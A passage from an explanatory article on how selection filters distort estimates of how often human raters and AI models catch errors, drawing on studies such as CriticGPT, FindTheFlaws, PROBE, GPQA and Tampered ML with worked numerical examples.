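McAleese and colleagues ran a second test on bugs that raters had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. This set leaves out every bug that the original rater missed, whereas the planted set leaves out bugs that are very easy for critics, because a critic had to miss each one at least once.

Contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs, compared with 63% of the time on the bugs a rater had caught. They were judging overall quality, so these percentages are not detection rates, and the two sets of bugs also differed in kind and severity.

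An invented example shows how the second selection distorts a detection rate. Suppose ChatGPT makes 1,000 errors, 500 easy to find and 500 hard. A rater has an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. The first rater's review splits the errors into those found and those missed, and a second, equally good rater then reviews both groups.

| Set | Easy errors | Hard errors | Second rater finds |
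|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Caught by the first rater | 400 | 100 | 68% |
| Missed by the first rater | 100 | 400 | 32% |

A researcher who used only the caught errors would put the detection rate at 68% when it is really 50%. If the two raters are equally skilled and work under the same conditions, the rate on caught errors is an upper limit on the rate for all natural errors. The rate on planted bugs isn't a limit in either direction, because contractors chose what to plant and a critic influenced what they kept, so averaging the two rates wouldn't help estimate the rate for all natural errors.

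McAleese and colleagues also rechecked many ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. CriticGPT reviewed the answers, and when it reported a problem, a person reread the answer with its critique. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater without a critique reviewed answers that had been rated flawless, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

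These figures show that raters miss serious natural errors, but not how often. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and people may have accepted some false objections. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the model invented. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many serious flaws the first raters caught.

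### Comparing people with models

A filter can distort a comparison between people and models, as it did for detectors D and E. Suppose a pool has 500 slips and 500 omissions. A model finds 80% of the slips and 40% of the omissions, while human raters find 40% of the slips and 80% of the omissions. The table shows their rates when the model and the raters each review the errors afresh.

| Set | Model | Raters |
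|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 60% | 60% |
| Errors the model missed once | 50% | 70% |
| Errors a rater missed once | 70% | 50% |

Keeping only the errors the model misses leaves 100 slips and 300 omissions, a mix that favors the raters. Keeping only the errors a rater misses instead leaves 300 slips and 100 omissions, which favors the model. A researcher who used either set could report a 20-point gap between two equally skilled checkers.

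Filtering out errors that a model catches puts models at a disadvantage against human reviewers, so the comparison is more informative when the models still do better. In the CriticGPT study, the bugs had to get past ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, yet both ChatGPT and the final CriticGPT caught more of them than people did. If people had caught more, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the filter could have caused it.

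The handicap was probably small, though, because the rule was lenient and contractors didn't always follow it. CriticGPT also had an advantage because its training included thousands of bugs planted in the same way. That training can't fully explain the result, since ChatGPT didn't have it and still did better than the reviewers.

Like detector D, human raters can lose more than the filtering model does if they have the same weakness to a greater degree. Suppose the model finds 80% of slips and 60% of omissions, while raters find every slip but only 42% of omissions. On the full pool, the raters lead by 71% to 70%. The model's misses consist of 100 slips and 200 omissions, and on these the model leads by 67% to 61%. Ruling this out requires testing both the raters and the model on some of the discarded errors as well.

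The same problem arises when the answer key consists of errors that people found. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI coding agents search the original code. The most successful, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8% of these bugs, but only 6.7% of the 8,285 bugs it reported were among those the maintainers had fixed.

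Each side therefore looks poor when judged against the other's finds. False reports explain little of this, since a panel of language models judged about 85% of the agents' findings to be real bugs. The panel agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings where both reached a verdict. Maintainers may also have known about some bugs and left them alone, so the 6.7% isn't a human detection rate. Paina and colleagues estimate that only 26% to 47% of even a perfect bug finder's reports would match the maintainers' eventual fixes.

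The agents and maintainers also tend to find different types of bug. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported format, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. A test built from either side's misses would reflect these differences.

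### Model-written bugs shown to programmers

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 plant a subtle bug in correct solutions to programming contest problems. They ran the contests' own tests to confirm that each altered program failed, then asked GPT-4 whether the program was correct. They kept 325 programs whose bugs GPT-4 missed, mixed them with 325 correct solutions to other problems, and had people review them.

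Two programmers independently judged each program. To call it flawed, they had to supply a test case that it failed, and to call it correct, they had to supply four that it passed. Both agreed with the original label on all but 32 of the 650 problems. Even if all 32 were flawed programs, both programmers were right about 293 (90%) of the 325 bugs, all of which GPT-4 had missed during filtering.

Recchia and colleagues later compared newer models with a human baseline. The human row in the table measures agreement between two programmers, because it scores the second programmer against the first one's verdicts rather than against the tests. The researchers left a few problems they considered unreliable out of all the figures.

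| Reviewer | Flawed programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second programmer | 97.8% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 97.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 17.5% |

People's lead over GPT-4 on this set means little, because the filter kept the bugs that GPT-4 missed. The comparison with o3-mini is fairer, since o3-mini wasn't used in the filtering, and people and o3-mini did about equally well. GPT-4o did worst on the flawed programs. It may have inherited blind spots from GPT-4, though Llama 3.3 70B, which comes from another company, did only slightly better.

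These programmers did far better than the CriticGPT study might lead a reader to expect, even though GPT-4 models filtered the bugs in both cases. A contest problem specifies exactly what the program must do, and having to supply test cases gave the programmers a reason to run the code carefully. They also only had to judge whether a program worked, whereas the CriticGPT reviewers had to write comments that identified the bug. How well people handle errors that a model missed therefore depends heavily on the task.

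### Panels of raters as filters

A researcher who wants a test that is hard for people can keep only the errors that human raters miss. But human reviews are expensive, so panels are small and many of the misses are due to chance. Suppose raters each have an 80% chance of finding each of 900 errors and a 10% chance of finding each of another 100. A single rater would miss about 180 of the first group and 90 of the second, so about two-thirds of the missed errors would be ones that raters usually find.

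| Keep rule | Easier errors kept | Hard errors kept | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater misses | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| At least two of three miss | 94 | 97 | 51% |
| All three miss | 7 | 73 | 91% |

With one rater, two-thirds of the kept errors are ones that most people would find. The strictest rule works much better but takes more reviewing. Even if reviewing stops as soon as someone finds an error, three rounds take about 1,390 reviews. At 50 minutes each, as in the CriticGPT study, that is nearly 1,160 hours for 80 errors.

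A researcher can reduce the cost of a panel by giving it less time. For *QuALITY*, a reading test with articles of several thousand words, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave five people 45 seconds per multiple-choice question to search the article and choose an answer. They counted a question as hard if most of the five got it wrong, and about half of the 6,737 questions in the finished test were hard. Readers without a time limit first had to agree on an answer and confirm that the question was clear.

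Pang and colleagues then measured human accuracy with new readers, who had no time limit and had never worked on the same article. The majority answer of three such readers was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the rest. The filter had therefore selected questions that people get wrong when they skim, most of which careful readers can answer.

A researcher who filters planted errors with human raters needs new raters to measure the detection rate. Unlike a model, the original raters can't simply be retested, because they may remember an answer or repeat their earlier reasoning.

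Experts and non-experts also select different errors. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, tested three planted errors on one programmer and two clinical psychologists. All three objected on ethical grounds to a software plan that included surveillance with a hidden way to opt out. Only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let an attacker insert commands into a database. A panel of psychologists would have kept the database flaw as a hard error, while a panel of programmers might have discarded it. Three people are too few to support a general claim, but the example shows how raters' expertise can change which errors are kept.

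GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, uses both experts and non-experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field answered 65% of its 448 questions correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with access to the web. Guessing would score 25%. The hardest subset, Diamond, has 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

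Keeping only questions that non-experts miss and two experts answer in agreement with the key helps exclude questions whose key is wrong. Non-experts' answers would probably differ from a wrong key too, but two experts are unlikely to agree with the same wrong key. A similar filter for planted errors would keep those that experts find and non-experts miss. Measuring the gap between the two groups would then require new experts and non-experts, because the errors were chosen for the gap between the original ones.

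### Recovering the rate for the whole pool

Raters can miss most of the planted errors that the filter keeps without missing most of the errors in the whole candidate pool. To estimate the miss rate for the whole pool, the researcher also has to show raters a random sample of the errors the filter discarded. For example, if the filter keeps 10% of the pool, and raters miss 70% of the kept errors and 20% of the discarded ones, they miss 25% of the errors overall.

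```
pool miss rate = (share kept × miss rate on kept)
               + (share discarded × miss rate on discarded)

               = (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.90 × 0.20)
               = 0.25
```

Raters miss 25% of the whole pool, compared with 70% of the kept errors. The kept errors account for only 7 of those 25 percentage points because they are a small part of the pool. The calculation works with any detector, however closely its misses match the raters', because it uses the raters' measured miss rates on both the kept and the discarded errors.

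As in the validity check, raters should see kept and discarded errors mixed together and unlabelled. If they review 100 of each, the margin of error for the pool is about seven points either way. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the discarded errors, so reviewing 180 of those and 20 kept ones would reduce the margin to under six points, but the estimate for the kept set would be very rough.

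Invalid items, which contain no real error, have to be removed before calculating miss rates. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items, and 30 of the 100 kept by the filter are invalid. Raters correctly accept all 30, but the scoring counts these as misses. Removing them leaves 40 misses among 70 real errors, so the miss rate for kept items falls from 70% to 57%, and the rate for the whole pool falls from 25% to about 23%.

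*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of correction to estimate how many of its items were valid. Each item pairs a plan for a machine learning experiment with a copy in which a language model has planted a flaw in the method. After automatic checks, the researchers removed pairs that a panel of models had solved too easily. People with graduate-level training then reviewed a sample that deliberately overrepresented difficult pairs.

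| How many of three strong models chose correctly | Pairs in the full set | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

Of the 210 pairs reviewed, 79% were valid. Weighting each group by its share of the full set raises the estimate to 86%, with a margin of about five points. This weighting assumes that the reviewed pairs are typical of their group, which is uncertain because 82 of them came from other papers chosen to suit the reviewers' expertise.

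Ebadian and colleagues designed the reviews to check the labels, and the results don't provide a human detection rate. The reviewers saw both plans side by side with the differences highlighted, and they knew that one had been altered. They first chose the sounder plan without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real. A rater who sees a single flawed plan in ordinary work has a much harder task.

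### From planted errors to natural ones

Even a perfect estimate of the raters' miss rate on the candidate pool describes only errors that a rewriter produces on request. Suppose half the pool's errors are slips and half are omissions, and raters miss 10% of the slips and 40% of the omissions. They then miss 25% of the pool. If 80% of a model's natural errors were omissions and the rest were slips, raters with the same miss rates would miss 34% of them.

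A researcher who knew the natural mix of error types could correct for it in the same way as for discarded errors, but errors of the same type can still differ. Paina and colleagues sorted bugs into 33 types and compared individual bugs within each type. Separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Matching the types would therefore not have made the two sets of bugs equivalent.

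People's expectations also matter. Raters in a planted-error study may know that many of the answers are wrong, while someone who uses a good model every day expects it to be right. In a separate study, *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always correct. After researching its answers online, people became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

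A change in the instructions during the *FindTheFlaws* project offers some support for the same conclusion. Doctors were reviewing GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, and about 80% of those answers were wrong. For the last 170 of the 319 questions, the researchers told the doctors that GPT-4 did poorly on this set. One doctor, who reviewed every question, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the official answer more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other doctors, who shared a second round of reviews, showed no significant change. The questions also differed before and after the new instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

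The errors in those medical answers are natural, since nobody asked GPT-4 to make them. Another group of doctors rejected only 44% of the wrong answers, along with 8% of the correct ones. This is closer to a natural detection rate than any figure from planted bugs, but selection affects it too. The researchers left out questions that a quick web search could answer, which probably made the errors harder to catch. They also left out 97 questions on which neither of the first two doctors had reached the official answer. Some of those official answers may have been wrong, but others were probably right, and dropping those questions removed errors that doctors tend to miss.

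In another approach, McAleese and colleagues used contest problems with tests that could settle which solutions were correct. They sampled ChatGPT's solutions and gave contractors pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and reviews written by a critic didn't help significantly. The failures were natural, but the contractors knew that exactly one of the two solutions was wrong, and the researchers had chosen the problems to be hard.

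To measure the natural miss rate directly, a researcher would have raters judge a random sample of a model's ordinary answers, then use a more reliable method to find which answers were wrong. If 5% of the answers contained a serious error, the sample would need about 2,000 answers to include 100 with serious errors. At 50 minutes per review, the raters would need nearly 1,700 hours, not counting the more reliable check. A planted-error study needs only 100 altered answers and a similar number of controls, which would take about 170 hours to review.
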